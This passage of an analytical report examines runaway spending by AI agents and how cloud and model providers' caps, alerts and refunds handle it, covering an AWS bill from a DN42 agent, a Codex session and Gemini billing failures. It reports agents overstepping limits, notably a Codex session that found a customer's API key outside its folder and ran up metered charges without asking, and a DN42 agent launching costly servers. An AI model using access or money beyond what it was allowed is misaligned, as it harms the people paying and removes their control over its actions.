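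About a day after the run began, the operator saw the charges on a payment card and stopped the agent. The operator still wanted the maintainers to approve the request, and promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. On 10 May, someone claiming to be the same user emailed the DN42 mailing list, saying the AWS bill was $6,531.30 and asking for donations in cryptocurrency. The members refused. The operator also argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

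### How much of this outsiders could check

DN42's members could read what the agent wrote, but only the operator and AWS could see the AWS account, so the operator is the only source for the size of the bill, the card charge and the reduction. One member had suspected a scam on the first morning, before anyone asked for money, because the talk of deadlines and AWS seemed odd for an agent. The donation request fits that suspicion, but the reported reduction fits it less well, since a fraudster collecting for a $6,531 debt has little reason to announce that most of it is gone.

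The $6,531 charge is plausible, but the five machines alone don't explain it. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $300 over 24 hours. A member who refused to donate mentioned 30 servers, or six copies of the set, which would cost $1,800. The remaining $4,700 or so would have to come from load balancers, outgoing data and other services, or from a higher hourly rate.

### Why a budget alert would have come too late

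AWS customers can set a budget that, when exceeded, sends an alert or triggers an action such as restricting the account. InfoQ reports that the billing data used for both can be up to 24 hours old. At an even rate, the agent would have spent about $272 an hour and passed a $50 threshold in 11 minutes. If the data was a day old, the alert would have arrived at about the same time as the card charge.

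The loss before somebody stops a run is roughly

loss = r(d + t)

where r is the spending per hour, d is the delay before a warning arrives and t is the time a person takes to react. With a 24-hour delay, the operator loses the full $6,531 even by reacting instantly. AWS also keeps an activity log, CloudTrail, which records each command to start a machine within minutes. With a five-minute delay and half an hour to react, the loss falls to about $159. The true figure might be lower still, because the duplicate deployments probably made the later hours more expensive than the first.

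An alert based on launches also has limits. The operator has to decide in advance which machines count as expensive, and can't tell from a launch how much data the machine will send. Some large bills involve no new machines. InfoQ describes a three-person agency, with a normal AWS bill of $10 to $15 a month, that was charged $14,000 for a single day after thieves took its access keys and used them to run AI models. The cause was theft, not an agent that failed to stop, but the billing delay was the same. An alert on calls to the models could have caught it early.

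### What each control would have cost

The operator could have chosen among several controls that already existed. Live billing would have required work by AWS.

| Control | When it acts | Cost to the operator | Cost to AWS | Likely effect on this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small rented server and no AWS key | Before the run | About $5 a month | A lost sale | A bill of about $5, plus model use |
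| A rule that blocks large machines | At launch | Set-up time and a separate account | Little, since the feature exists | None of the five machines starts |
| An alert on machine launches | Within minutes | Set-up time and somebody to respond | Little, since the log exists | A bill of perhaps $160 |
| A budget alert or anomaly alert | Up to a day later | A few minutes of set-up | Little, since both exist | Almost none |
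| Live billing with a cut-off | Within minutes, if AWS built it | Choosing an amount | New billing systems and some wrongful cut-offs | A bill close to the chosen amount |

Blocking large machines seems to offer the most protection for the least trouble. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, argues that an agent limited to small machines can do only limited damage. This is slightly overstated, because an agent that keeps rerunning its template can start hundreds of small machines. Still, the agent would have spent money far more slowly, giving the late alerts more time to work. The drawback is that a person has to approve an exception whenever an agent needs a large machine.

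The easiest controls to set up are the least useful here. AWS's anomaly detection is free and takes ten minutes to enable, according to DevToCash's *Build an AWS Cost Anomaly Agent* (2026). It sends an email naming the service and the excess amount, but on a busy account an engineer may need an hour to trace the cause, so people ignore the messages. The DN42 operator could easily have found the cause, but the email would have arrived too late.

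Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, has called for at least near-real-time billing. AWS would bear most of the cost of building it, and customers would bear some of the cost of its errors. In July 2026, AWS sent customers estimated charges of up to $2.5 trillion because of a pricing error. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) mentions a user with 19 cents of actual charges and an estimate of $2.5 billion. Amazon said the estimates did not reflect actual usage (Shanklin, 2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*). An automatic cut-off that relied on those estimates could have taken a working online shop offline over a bill of a few cents. Putting each agent in its own account, which InfoQ recommends for other reasons, would limit a mistaken cut-off to that agent.

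### The costs to people outside the contract

DN42's members lost time, though apparently not bandwidth. The agent's pull request was still waiting for approval when the operator stopped the run, so the scan probably never reached the network. If it had, a scan at 100 gigabits per second could have filled a thousand 100-megabit connections, and many members rent small servers with links between 100 megabits and one gigabit. Even at the operator's revised limit of 100 megabits, the scan would have filled one of the slowest links if the agent had aimed all its traffic at one member.

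Scans are common on DN42. Many members don't object, Lan Tian explains, because a scan can reveal a badly configured firewall. DN42's *Policies* ask anyone planning a scan to announce it on the mailing list and let others opt out, but note that this can't be enforced technically. DN42 also explains that its volunteers have to question every request for an unusually large block of addresses because the supply is limited. An agent can write these requests in seconds, and each one takes up a volunteer's time.

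Other volunteer projects have faced the same imbalance. *AI POLICY*, from the open-source search engine SearXNG, calls AI-generated submissions "extractive" when they take more time to review than they are worth to the project. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that the volunteer chat network reaffirmed a ban on agents able to "wander", after earlier ones had caused trouble for their administrators. Neither project gives a figure for its losses.

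Sites that pay for bandwidth have more exact figures, but these concern crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, almost 10 of them in a single day, costing the site more than $5,000. The site blocked the crawler and sought reimbursement from the company behind it. It then blocked AI crawlers generally, which cut its daily traffic from about 800 gigabytes to 200 and saved around $1,500 a month. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that automated programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. These programs request obscure pages that its nearby caches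 don't hold, so its central data centres have to supply them.

In the Read the Docs case, the loss was about as large as the DN42 operator's original bill, but it fell on the site, which had no control over how the crawler worked. A crawler's owner pays little for repeated downloads and may not notice them, whereas the DN42 operator could see the charges on a card statement.

### When the victims add to the bill

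Once the members decided that the agent meant harm, they reached what Lan Tian describes as a "silent consensus" in the chat to waste its tokens and AWS resources. They had it calculate how long its impossible scan would take and build a website listing each member's "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level". One maintainer sent it to a page of generated nonsense intended to fill up its history, but the agent replied that the page contained only random words.

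Each exchange added to the charges for the model, which may have been billed separately from AWS. It also kept the rented machines waiting, at an average of $272 an hour. Only an itemised bill could show how much of the $6,531 the members caused. Some of the time they spent was plainly entertainment, and Lan Tian filed the account under "Fun", so their lost time is just as hard to value.

Under Calabresi's test, the operator should bear the original spending, which it could have prevented most cheaply. The members should bear the costs they deliberately added once they could have shut the agent out, because they could have avoided those costs for free by rejecting the request and blocking the account. If the operator pays for everything, outsiders have no reason to avoid adding to the bill, and computing wasted on a joke is a loss to society no matter who is charged for it.

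There are still practical reasons to leave the whole bill with the operator. Volunteers don't have the evidence to separate the cost of honest questions from the cost of deliberate waste, and they might stop replying to uninvited agents if they could owe money for a badly judged reply. The waste may even have shortened the run, because the operator acted only after seeing the charges, but a plain warning to the operator might have worked sooner and cost nothing. A workable rule would be to charge the operator for any delay caused by honest questions, however slow or numerous, but not for deliberate waste, though a court might not draw the line there. At DN42, the operator bore both kinds of cost, except for what AWS forgave.

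### Who paid, and what they changed

The operator could have stopped this run most easily, by using a $5 server or a key that could not start large machines. AWS is better placed to protect customers who have never heard of such restrictions. It could block the largest machines on new accounts until the customer asks for them, though customers who need them immediately would face some delay.

The operator paid AWS $1,894, plus any separate charges for the model, and the volunteers gave their time. AWS gave up $4,637.30, or 71% of the bill, in what appears to be a goodwill refund. Its actual loss was smaller, and it still made money if supplying the services cost it less than 29% of the list price. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that Google reduced an £11,550 bill for an AI training job to £2,887.72, almost exactly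 a quarter, which was still 16 months of the customer's disposable income. Refunds like these help customers who complain, but they don't change the settings for the next customer.

The operator's plan for a restricted key would have dealt with the main fault. But InfoQ also quotes the operator's conclusion that "next time a better agent is needed", which would again leave the spending to an agent's judgment. DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part. The rule will be harder to apply to agents that don't identify themselves as agents, and about two months earlier another agent had submitted a correct registration request. AWS reduced the bill, but InfoQ mentions no change to AWS's billing delay or default permissions.

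## A coding agent that moved from a subscription to metered billing

The DN42 agent spent money through a cloud account its operator had given it for the job. Two months later, in July 2026, another agent ran up charges on an account nobody had told it to use. The customer who got the bill, posting as dev112, described the incident on OpenAI's developer forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026).

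OpenAI sells its models through ChatGPT subscriptions and through its API, the interface developers use to build the models into their own software, and bills the two separately. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and includes an allowance for Codex, the company's coding agent. API billing is metered. The developer's software sends a key, a kind of password, with each request, and OpenAI charges the account that the key belongs to.

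### What happened on 19 July

The customer had split a large job, analysing images and videos, among ten Codex sessions on a subscription, and told each to keep working until its share was complete. The instructions ruled out the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the API, because the customer had no plan to use it. One session ran out of allowance and would have had to wait until 25 July for more. According to the customer, it carried on through the API, using a key that belonged to the customer's own application. The key was in the project's main folder, a few levels above the agent's working folder.

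OpenAI's billing data for 19 July lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. Three automatic recharges took $329.25 from the customer's card, and the bill for the month came to $812.47. The customer already had several limits in place.

| Limit | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription allowance | Used up until 25 July | The subscription session stopped, but metered charges built up |
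| API spending limit | $600 a month | July's spending reached $812.47 |
| Spending alerts | At 80% and 100% of the limit | The customer found the charges on the billing dashboard |
| Ceiling on automatic recharges | $600 a month | Three recharges went through during the run |

The full cost was higher, because the agent also used a key to Google's Gemini models. The live application used the same key, so the customer can't separate the agent's charges from the application's.

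This is one customer's account, though invoices, screenshots and a billing export support it. The price of $7.28 per million tokens on GPT-5.5 is also believable. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a much larger bill, also mainly for GPT-5.5, which works out at $2.16 per million. Caching probably explains much of the difference, since a batch of separate images and videos offers less to reuse than a long coding run.

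The order of events is less certain. The customer says that the agent reached the subscription limit before it switched to metered billing. But the customer also cites the saved transcript by line number, and the message about the limit is in its last few lines, after the passages in which the agent prepares the paid work. If the paid requests began before that message, the agent switched while it still had some allowance left, and the limit didn't cause the switch.

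The agent was still working through the items it had been given, so it wasn't stuck either, but the customer doesn't say whether the results were any good. Waiting until 25 July would have added nothing to the bill. If the results were usable, the $453 bought a head start that the customer had not asked for. It would have been about six days, or more if the next allowance would also have run out.

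### A key treated as permission to spend

Another forum member summarized the problem: "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost". A key identifies the account to charge but doesn't record what the account holder wanted to buy, or for how much. A request from the customer's application and one from an agent that has strayed from its task therefore look much the same to the billing system.

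The customer had expected Codex to ask before spending money because, in the customer's years of using Claude Code, it had always stopped first or found a free alternative. "I don't mind an agent spending money; I mind it deciding to," the customer wrote. The customer could not have found the mistake in Codex's request log, which recorded only subscription use.

### Two limits that did not add up

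The subscription allowance and the API spending limit each covered one channel, and neither counted what the agent spent at Google. An operator who thinks of "my limit with OpenAI" as one number can therefore make an expensive mistake, because the same work costs far more under metered billing. *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* (DevToolsPicks) mentions a developer who used 10 billion tokens in eight months on a Claude subscription for $800. At Anthropic's API prices, the bill would have passed $15,000, about 19 times as much.

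When an agent can draw only on a subscription, running out of allowance does stop it. Ten days after the incident, another Codex customer lost an entire usage window to what looked like a restart loop and got nothing for it. The forum post on the loss, *GPT-5.6*, is a complaint about wasted allowance.

The two limits also protect different parties. Because the subscription price is fixed, extra use costs OpenAI money, and the allowance limits that loss. Extra API use brings in revenue, and the spending limit protects the customer. In July the allowance held, but API charges went past the spending limit. The customer briefly wondered whether this was the business model, and decided that it wasn't. Slow tallying of charges could also explain the overshoot. Still, OpenAI has a stronger financial reason to make the allowance work.

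### How automatic recharge turns a balance into credit

A prepaid account normally has a built-in stop control. The customer buys credit, each request uses some of it, and requests fail when it is gone. The most a runaway run can cost is the balance. With automatic recharge, the seller charges a stored card whenever the balance runs low, and the work continues. If the opening balance is B and the seller adds an amount A each time, then after n recharges the run can have cost as much as

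B + nA

With no cap on n, the only limit on spending is the card's limit. The customer still pays before each block of service, but has in effect agreed in advance to pay for whatever the agent uses.

A monthly ceiling on recharges limits spending again, but the limit may be higher than the customer expects. Someone who starts July with $212.47 in credit and has a $600 recharge ceiling can spend $812.47 that month without breaching it. That may have happened here, but the customer doesn't give the balance at the start of the month.

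Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had the same arrangement but with larger refills: his account added $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Jenkins checked a usage dashboard over dinner and saw that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. Many of Maxio's staff have spending limits and must ask for more, but Jenkins had no limit. He blamed some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on a habit of cheerfully approving its suggestions, so this is only partly a case of an agent that failed to stop.

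The recharge amount affects how soon anyone notices an overrun. With $100 recharges, a $1,000 overrun produces ten card charges, and the first few may prompt someone to check the account, whereas a $1,000 recharge produces only one charge. Jenkins later moved simple tasks to cheaper models and installed tools that shorten the agent's replies. Lichtenberg mentions no change to the recharge setting.

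DevToolsPicks advises Claude users to turn automatic recharge off. That makes sense for an account that only agents use. If the account also runs a live application, the application's users get errors when the balance runs out, so a business has a good reason to keep recharge on. The business can limit agents' spending and keep the application running by giving agents a separate prepaid account with no recharge, as long as they can't access the application's API key.

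### The refund requests

In its first reply, OpenAI confirmed that it bills such requests as API use, separately from the subscription, and asked the customer for invoice numbers and two or three request identifiers. Before the customer could answer, a support specialist closed the case without compensation, citing the terms of use. Google's support gave the same answer about the Gemini charges.

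The customer filed again with invoices, usage data and parts of the transcript, but still had no request identifiers to send, because request logging had been off on 19 July and turning it on later doesn't recover old requests. The billed account's owner emailed and was told to log in and use the help chat, where an automated assistant would not pass the conversation to a person. After the forum post, an OpenAI employee apologised and wrote that the team had responded to the case. OpenAI then closed the thread, saying it was reviewing the issue internally, and announced no outcome there.

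AWS forgave 71% of the DN42 bill, but at the time of the forum post, this customer had received nothing from either company despite spending a lot of time asking.

### What the customer proposed

The first proposal was to require explicit consent before an agent moves from a subscription to metered billing. Codex already had a version of this: when the allowance ran out, it stopped and offered a choice between waiting and paying, and nobody chose to pay. The customer later conceded in the thread that the charges arose outside that screen, so a better prompt there would not have prevented them. The protection has to apply to the API key itself, either by giving each key its own budget or by storing keys where the agent can't read them.

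The second was a spending limit for each task, so that an operator could approve up to $20, for example, instead of answering a yes-or-no question, which people soon click through without reading. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of Claude Code to companies at about $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users, which is a rough guide to a sensible default. A $30 daily limit would therefore not interrupt most developers, and it would have stopped the July run after about a fifteenth of its OpenAI charges. But the limit works only if a single counter tracks every paid request. A run budget inside Codex would have missed the July run's OpenAI charges, and OpenAI can't count what an agent spends at Google.

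The third proposal, which requires the least of the seller, is that a spending limit should either cut off service or be labeled as advisory. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI offered a separate hard limit that makes requests fail once recorded spending reaches the chosen amount. OpenAI's ordinary alerts do not stop requests. If the hard limit existed in July, the customer may not have turned it on, and a clear label would prevent that kind of misunderstanding.

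A working $600 limit would have helped less than it seems. Without the agent, July's bill would have been about $359. If that use was spread evenly over the month, the agent could have spent about $380 before reaching the limit. The cut-off would then have saved $73 of the agent's charges and disabled the customer's application until August. A monthly limit has to allow for a month of normal business, and an agent can use up that whole allowance in a day.

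### Was it the customer's fault?

One participant in the thread called the incident "a user-error", comparing the exposed key to an unprotected treasure chest whose contents the agent needed. The customer accepted responsibility. The criticism is fair as far as the key goes, because the customer knew it was there and could have moved it out of reach in a few minutes. Afterwards the customer disabled and replaced the exposed keys, and added a rule to every task that the agent must not use paid services and must stop when it reaches a limit. Disabling the keys is a much stronger safeguard than the rule, which again depends on the agent's judgment.

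The customer is harder to blame for the open-ended goal, because OpenAI encourages this way of working. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes single Codex runs of more than six hours, often while its staff are asleep. Running several agents at once is also fairly common. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three at some point each week. The customer's session was using a built-in "goal" mode, which restarts the model as soon as it finishes a turn. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examined one archive of 3,808 sessions and found that the 52 in goal mode had used half of all the input tokens, about 72 times as much per session as the others, though people presumably choose the mode for their biggest jobs.

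OpenAI also had some warning. In its safety report for GPT-5.6, the model running the session, OpenAI noted that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in coding tests, though still rarely. OpenAI can see this combination of a spare key and a persistent agent across all its customers, while any one customer may encounter it only once. It could have Codex ask before using any key that the operator hasn't assigned to the task. That would cause some false alarms, because coding agents often need an application's keys to test it. Another forum member pointed out that trying another route when one is blocked is also useful in most of the agents' work.

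Under Calabresi's test, therefore, the customer could most cheaply have protected this key, though OpenAI could have done so more cheaply for people who never thought about theirs. Refunding only spending beyond a preset limit would have given OpenAI a reason to make its limits work. OpenAI would have returned the $212.47 above the $600 limit, and the customer would have paid about $241 of the agent's charges.

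### When the advice came from the seller's own agent

The case against the seller is stronger in an incident from March 2026, which DevToolsPicks retells from a complaint on Claude Code's public issue page. A customer with a $200-a-month Claude subscription wanted to run jobs overnight during a promotion that doubled the usage allowance. The customer asked a guide agent built by Anthropic how to schedule them, and it recommended a method that used an API key. The jobs ran for two nights and cost more than $1,800, none of which the subscription covered.

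The figures in the retelling don't explain the whole bill. It describes requests of about 47,000 input tokens each, with dozens of requests an hour. The input would cost about $406 at 60 requests an hour for a full 48 hours, using the illustrative price of $3 per million tokens. A more expensive model, long outputs or several jobs running at once could explain the rest.

The software billed as documented. Anthropic warns on a help page that if a computer has an API key set in its environment, Claude Code will use the key instead of the subscription and the customer will pay API charges. But a customer who has just received instructions from the company's own agent has little reason to check them against a help page. The customer chose to run the jobs unattended with permission checks off, but did not knowingly choose metered billing.

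Anthropic could have prevented this more easily than the customer, by correcting the guide's advice and showing a notice whenever a subscriber starts a job with a key. The notice would have to appear during setup, because nobody would be there to read it while the job ran overnight. The customer asked for both changes, and the request was still open when DevToolsPicks described the case.

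## Rate limits and spending caps on Google's Gemini API

The Codex agent that overspent in July also ran up charges on Google's Gemini API, where customers can face at least five limits. Google publishes the size of most of these limits and the delay before some take effect. These figures can be used to calculate how much a runaway agent could spend before each limit stops it, and the results can be compared with customers' accounts.

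### A limit on speed

A rate limit is a ceiling on how fast a customer can use a service. According to Google's *Rate limits*, the company limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day, and exceeding any one of these limits produces an error. If the limit is 20 requests a minute, the 21st request in a minute fails even if the customer has used hardly any tokens. The limits apply to a whole project, Google's term for a group of resources and keys that a customer manages together, so adding a second key to the same project doesn't raise them.

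Many services enforce such limits with a method known as the token bucket. (The tokens in the name are permits, which may or may not correspond to pieces of text.) The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at r permits a minute. Each request uses up permits according to its size, and the service refuses a request if too few are left. A customer who has sent nothing for a while can therefore send a short burst, but over T minutes can use no more than

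b + rT

permits. The first term stops mattering after a few minutes. The second grows for as long as the run continues.

Suppose the limit is 2 million input tokens a minute and the price is the $3 per million that Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists for Gemini 4 Neon. A loop running at the limit would cost $6 a minute, $360 an hour and $8,640 a day, not counting output. Even if all the input came from the cache, at a twentieth of the price, the input would cost $432 a day.

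Rate limits work well for the provider. Many customers share the same processors, and one who sends too much in a single minute slows down the others. Google says the limits support fair usage, protect against abuse and maintain system performance. A loop that runs steadily at 90% of its limit causes none of these problems, and it brings in revenue. Google also raises the limits as a customer spends more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the queue for batch jobs holds 5 million tokens at the first paid tier and 500 million at the second.

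Google has since added a rate limit on spending, measured in dollars. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, dates it to 23 June 2026. The limit applies over a rolling ten-minute window, and its stated purpose is to protect customers against unexpected charges. The amount depends on the account's tier, which Google assigns by payment history. Each tier also has a monthly spending cap, according to Google's *Billing*.

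| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap | Limit per ten minutes | Time to reach the cap at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active billing account | $250 | $10 | About 4 hours |
| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 | $50 | Under 7 hours |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 | Under 17 hours, for a $20,000 cap |

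The $6-a-minute loop spends $60 in ten minutes, so the dollar limit would slow it down at either of the first two tiers. An earlier version of Google's page gave Tier 2 the same $200 limit as Tier 3, and a loop spending $200 every ten minutes could reach the $2,000 cap in about 100 minutes. Google applies the dollar limit according to an account's billing history and standing, so it doesn't protect everyone.

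### What a delay adds to a cap

A spending cap limits the total, but only if the provider knows the total in time. The excess is

overshoot = spending rate × enforcement delay

which is the formula from the DN42 case without the time a person takes to react. The $6-a-minute loop overshoots by $60 if the cap takes ten minutes to work, and by $8,640 if it takes a day. The size of the cap makes no difference to these amounts, so a very small cap protects less than it appears to. With a ten-minute delay, a $5 cap allows a bill of $65.

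A customer can allow for the delay by setting a lower cap, as Google recommends. The cap has to equal the most the customer is willing to spend minus the expected overshoot. For the same loop, the expected overshoot is $60, so a customer willing to spend at most $100 would need a cap of $40. If the customer's limit is below $60, no cap is low enough.

After Google introduced spending caps with a ten-minute delay, one customer argued in *Feature Request* that a loop could run up thousands of dollars in charges in that time, and that this risk was unacceptable for students and small firms. Reaching even $2,000 would require spending $200 a minute, or about 67 million input tokens a minute at $3 per million. Few small customers could get near that rate. The dollar limit has since made it impossible for the accounts it covers, which can exceed their caps by at most about $10, $50 or $200 in ten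 minutes, depending on the tier.

### Google's caps and who pays the excess

The tier cap is mandatory for most accounts. When an account reaches it, Google pauses the Gemini API for all the account's projects until the first of the next month.

Customers can also set a monthly spending cap on each project. Stephen and Babar (2026) announced this option on 16 March in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. They said that the cap has a delay of about ten minutes and that users must pay for any excess during that delay. Google's billing guide adds that batch jobs and agent sessions may run past the cap, and gives no maximum for the overrun.

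Google Cloud has a separate spending cap, which became generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). It covers four services, including the Gemini API. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap applies to one service in one project and blocks only new requests. Requests already under way still finish, and the customer pays for them. The cap doesn't shut down rented machines or storage, so an equivalent cap at AWS would have done little for the DN42 operator.

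This cap is also awkward for anyone who runs agents overnight. If an operator lifts it to let a job finish, it won't trigger again that month unless the operator also raises the amount, so lifting it on the 3rd without raising the amount leaves spending uncapped for four weeks.

Since March 2026, Google has also steered new customers towards prepayment. They buy at least $5 of credit, and every key on the account stops working when the balance reaches zero. Automatic reloading removes this protection, as in the July case, unless the customer sets a monthly limit on reloads. Even without reloading, the balance can fall below zero if the cut-off is late, and Google deducts the difference from the next purchase. If the customer never buys more credit, Google apparently bears the loss, which gives it a reason to keep this delay short.

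Other amounts that look like limits do not stop usage. Budget alerts do not pause services, according to *Spend caps*, from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Neither does a payment threshold, the amount of unpaid use at which Google charges the customer's card before the end of the month. According to *Google Cloud Is Moving Accounts To Threshold Billing* (Lane, 2026), Google said it was moving Lane's account to this system in November. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes a case of a misused key in which a Brazilian family business's threshold rose from R$2,000 to R$20,000 in 31 minutes.

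Customers also now pay for some failed requests. Google Cloud normally charges only for requests that succeed, but since 13 November 2026 it has charged for Gemini 4 outputs longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request later fails because the client or server timed out. Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in one reply, which would cost $15 on Neon. An agent that keeps retrying such a request now adds to the customer's bill each time, whereas Google previously covered the cost of the failures.

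### How spending raises the ceiling

Google upgrades accounts automatically, usually within ten minutes after they meet the criteria. A runaway agent can therefore help its account qualify for a higher cap.

A stuck agent could raise an account's spending cap from $250 to at least $20,000 in under five hours without anyone's approval. This could happen to a Tier 1 account that made its first payment, of $5, more than a month ago and has paid nothing since, if the agent spends as fast as the dollar limit allows and each charge clears at once. After 95 minutes, the account would have paid $100 in total and would qualify for Tier 2. At the new limit of $50 per ten minutes, it would take about three more hours to reach $1,000 and qualify for Tier 3. A project cap would stay the same, because Google keeps those separate, but one exists only if the customer has set it.

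Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, was billed A$25,672.86 (about $18,392) overnight. An attacker had found a forgotten app that Davies had published months earlier and sent it more than 60,000 requests. The app processed them with its own key, so the attacker didn't have to steal one. A cap works the same way whether the requests come from an attacker, as they did here, or from an agent in a loop.

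The A$10 budget only triggered an alert. By the time Davies saw it the next morning, A$10,000 had been charged to a credit card, and another A$15,000 was charged while Davies was talking to Google's support staff. The $2,000 cap for Tier 2 should have stopped the spending much earlier, but when the account's spending passed $1,000, Google moved it to Tier 3 without telling Davies, which raised the cap to at least $20,000. A cap that stayed at $2,000 and took effect within minutes would have prevented roughly $16,000 of the charges.

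Google eventually waived the bill, and the bank credited back the payments that had gone through. Davies also counted nine Google Cloud safety features that could have prevented the loss, all of them off by default. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes other customers whose keys were misused. After the article was published, Google reimbursed the two who had spoken on the record, but said it would continue to raise limits automatically. The limit of $200 per ten minutes that followed in June slows this kind of loss, since a bill like Davies's would take about 15 hours to build up.

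### Ninety-two hours past an €8 cap

In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a customer describes uploading a document of about 65,000 tokens in April 2026 to try out Deep Research Max, a preview version of Google's research agent. The project had a €1 spending cap, which the customer raised to €8 when the first attempt failed. Further attempts also ended in errors and showed no token use. The customer deleted an old chat, turned off the API key and decided that the model wasn't ready.

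Four days later, Google emailed to say it had paused the account for reaching its cap. At least one of the jobs had apparently kept running for more than 92 hours and read over 26 million tokens. The customer owed €138, on top of the €8 already in the account.

Those 26 million tokens equal about 400 readings of the document, or one every 14 minutes. The job used about 4,700 tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of one percent of the 2 million in the earlier example, so no ordinary rate limit would have stopped it. At an even pace, it cost about €1.60 an hour and would have passed €8 after five hours. A ten-minute delay in stopping it would then have added 26 cents. The actual overshoot implies a delay of about 87 hours.

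The customer guesses that Google's system recorded all the charges at once, at the end. If so, the cap could not have taken effect until the money had been spent. Google now warns that agent sessions may exceed a project cap, which would cover this case. But this means the cap may not hold for the kind of work most likely to run for days with nobody watching.

This is one person's account, though another customer in the thread reports being billed for research jobs that stayed "in progress" indefinitely. A separate complaint in *Gemini API cost suddenly skyrocketed* describes a call to Gemini 2.5 Pro that should have taken 30 seconds but ran for 37 hours and 41 minutes after an error.

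Only Google was in a good position to stop the 92-hour job. The customer had set a cap and turned off the key, and had no reason to think anything was still running. Google documented an expected response time of 20 to 60 minutes. A three-hour timeout would have given slow jobs ample time to finish and stopped this one before it cost €5.

Google's support staff agreed to a "courtesy adjustment" of roughly €120, which left the customer to pay about €18 and lose the €8. They explained that managing API use is "a shared responsibility". Under Calabresi's test, the customer should have paid €8 at most, and arguably nothing, since the job never produced an answer. There is no mention in the thread of a fix to the cap or the agent.

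### A loop that Google's own agent wrote

Another customer's bill came from code that an agent wrote, not from a long agent run. Build, an agent in Google's AI Studio, writes whole web applications from a description. In early June 2026, according to *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, it produced an application that called Gemini in a loop whose exit condition was never met. The customer ran the code as supplied and received a bill that the post describes as "very high", without giving the amount.

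Google Cloud's support staff said they couldn't deal with the dispute and sent the customer to the developer forum. The customer posted there again in *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code in Google AI Studio Build*, this time with screen recordings, and later asked for an update. No reply from Google appears in the thread.

The fault resembles the unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues found in published projects. Google could make Build limit attempts in every application, or check for a limit before the customer runs the code. The customer could in principle have spotted the loop, but people use an application builder largely to avoid reading code. Setting a project cap would have been easier, and the post doesn't say whether there was one. With a $20 cap and a loop spending $6 a minute, the bill would have been about $80.

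Google supplied both the agent and the model in this case, so it wrote the faulty code and sold the calls that the code made. It was better placed than an outside vendor to prevent the loss because it could see both the loop and the resulting charges.

### When the meter itself was wrong

Google has treated customers differently when its own billing system was at fault. From 7 to 14 April 2026, the system overcounted the web searches that Gemini models make to check their answers. In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), a customer compared logs with the bill and found 268 calls but 30,573 billed searches, about 114 per call.

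Google's staff admitted the fault and fixed it. They then identified and emailed all the affected customers, and announced that they had processed the corrections. One customer had already received a partial refund, but support called it a "one-time exception" rather than a correction. Some customers reported new overcharges in late April, and a prepaid customer in *Gemini Search Grounding Billing Anomaly* saw what looked like the same problem in late May.

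The caps failed as well. One customer with a A$2 limit reported charges of over A$100, and another had €290 in search charges and €10 of model use, none of which counted towards the cap. In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)*, a Google employee agreed that the caps should have caught the overcharging even though a bug caused it, and said the team had reproduced the problem. A cap can fail in this way at any setting if it tracks different figures from those used for the invoice.

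In an earlier and larger error, in August 2025, Google charged customers for images they had never generated. One customer reported more than $70,000 in charges. Google promised to refund everyone, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Google had no project caps then and introduced them seven months later, in an announcement that did not mention the incident. One customer with an $8,367 bill got 90% back, and support said this was the maximum. Google began crediting the remaining $838 only after the customer complained publicly nearly a year later, in *Following up on closed billing bug thread*.

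Google can refund a billing error more easily than the charges from a loop. A billing error affects many customers at once, so Google can find the cause in its own records, and it used no computing on images it never made. A single stuck job may have used processors for four days, and the customer has to show whose fault it was. Google therefore bears the loss most reliably when the loss is smallest, and it has less reason to fix the faults that waste computing.

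### Limits at other providers

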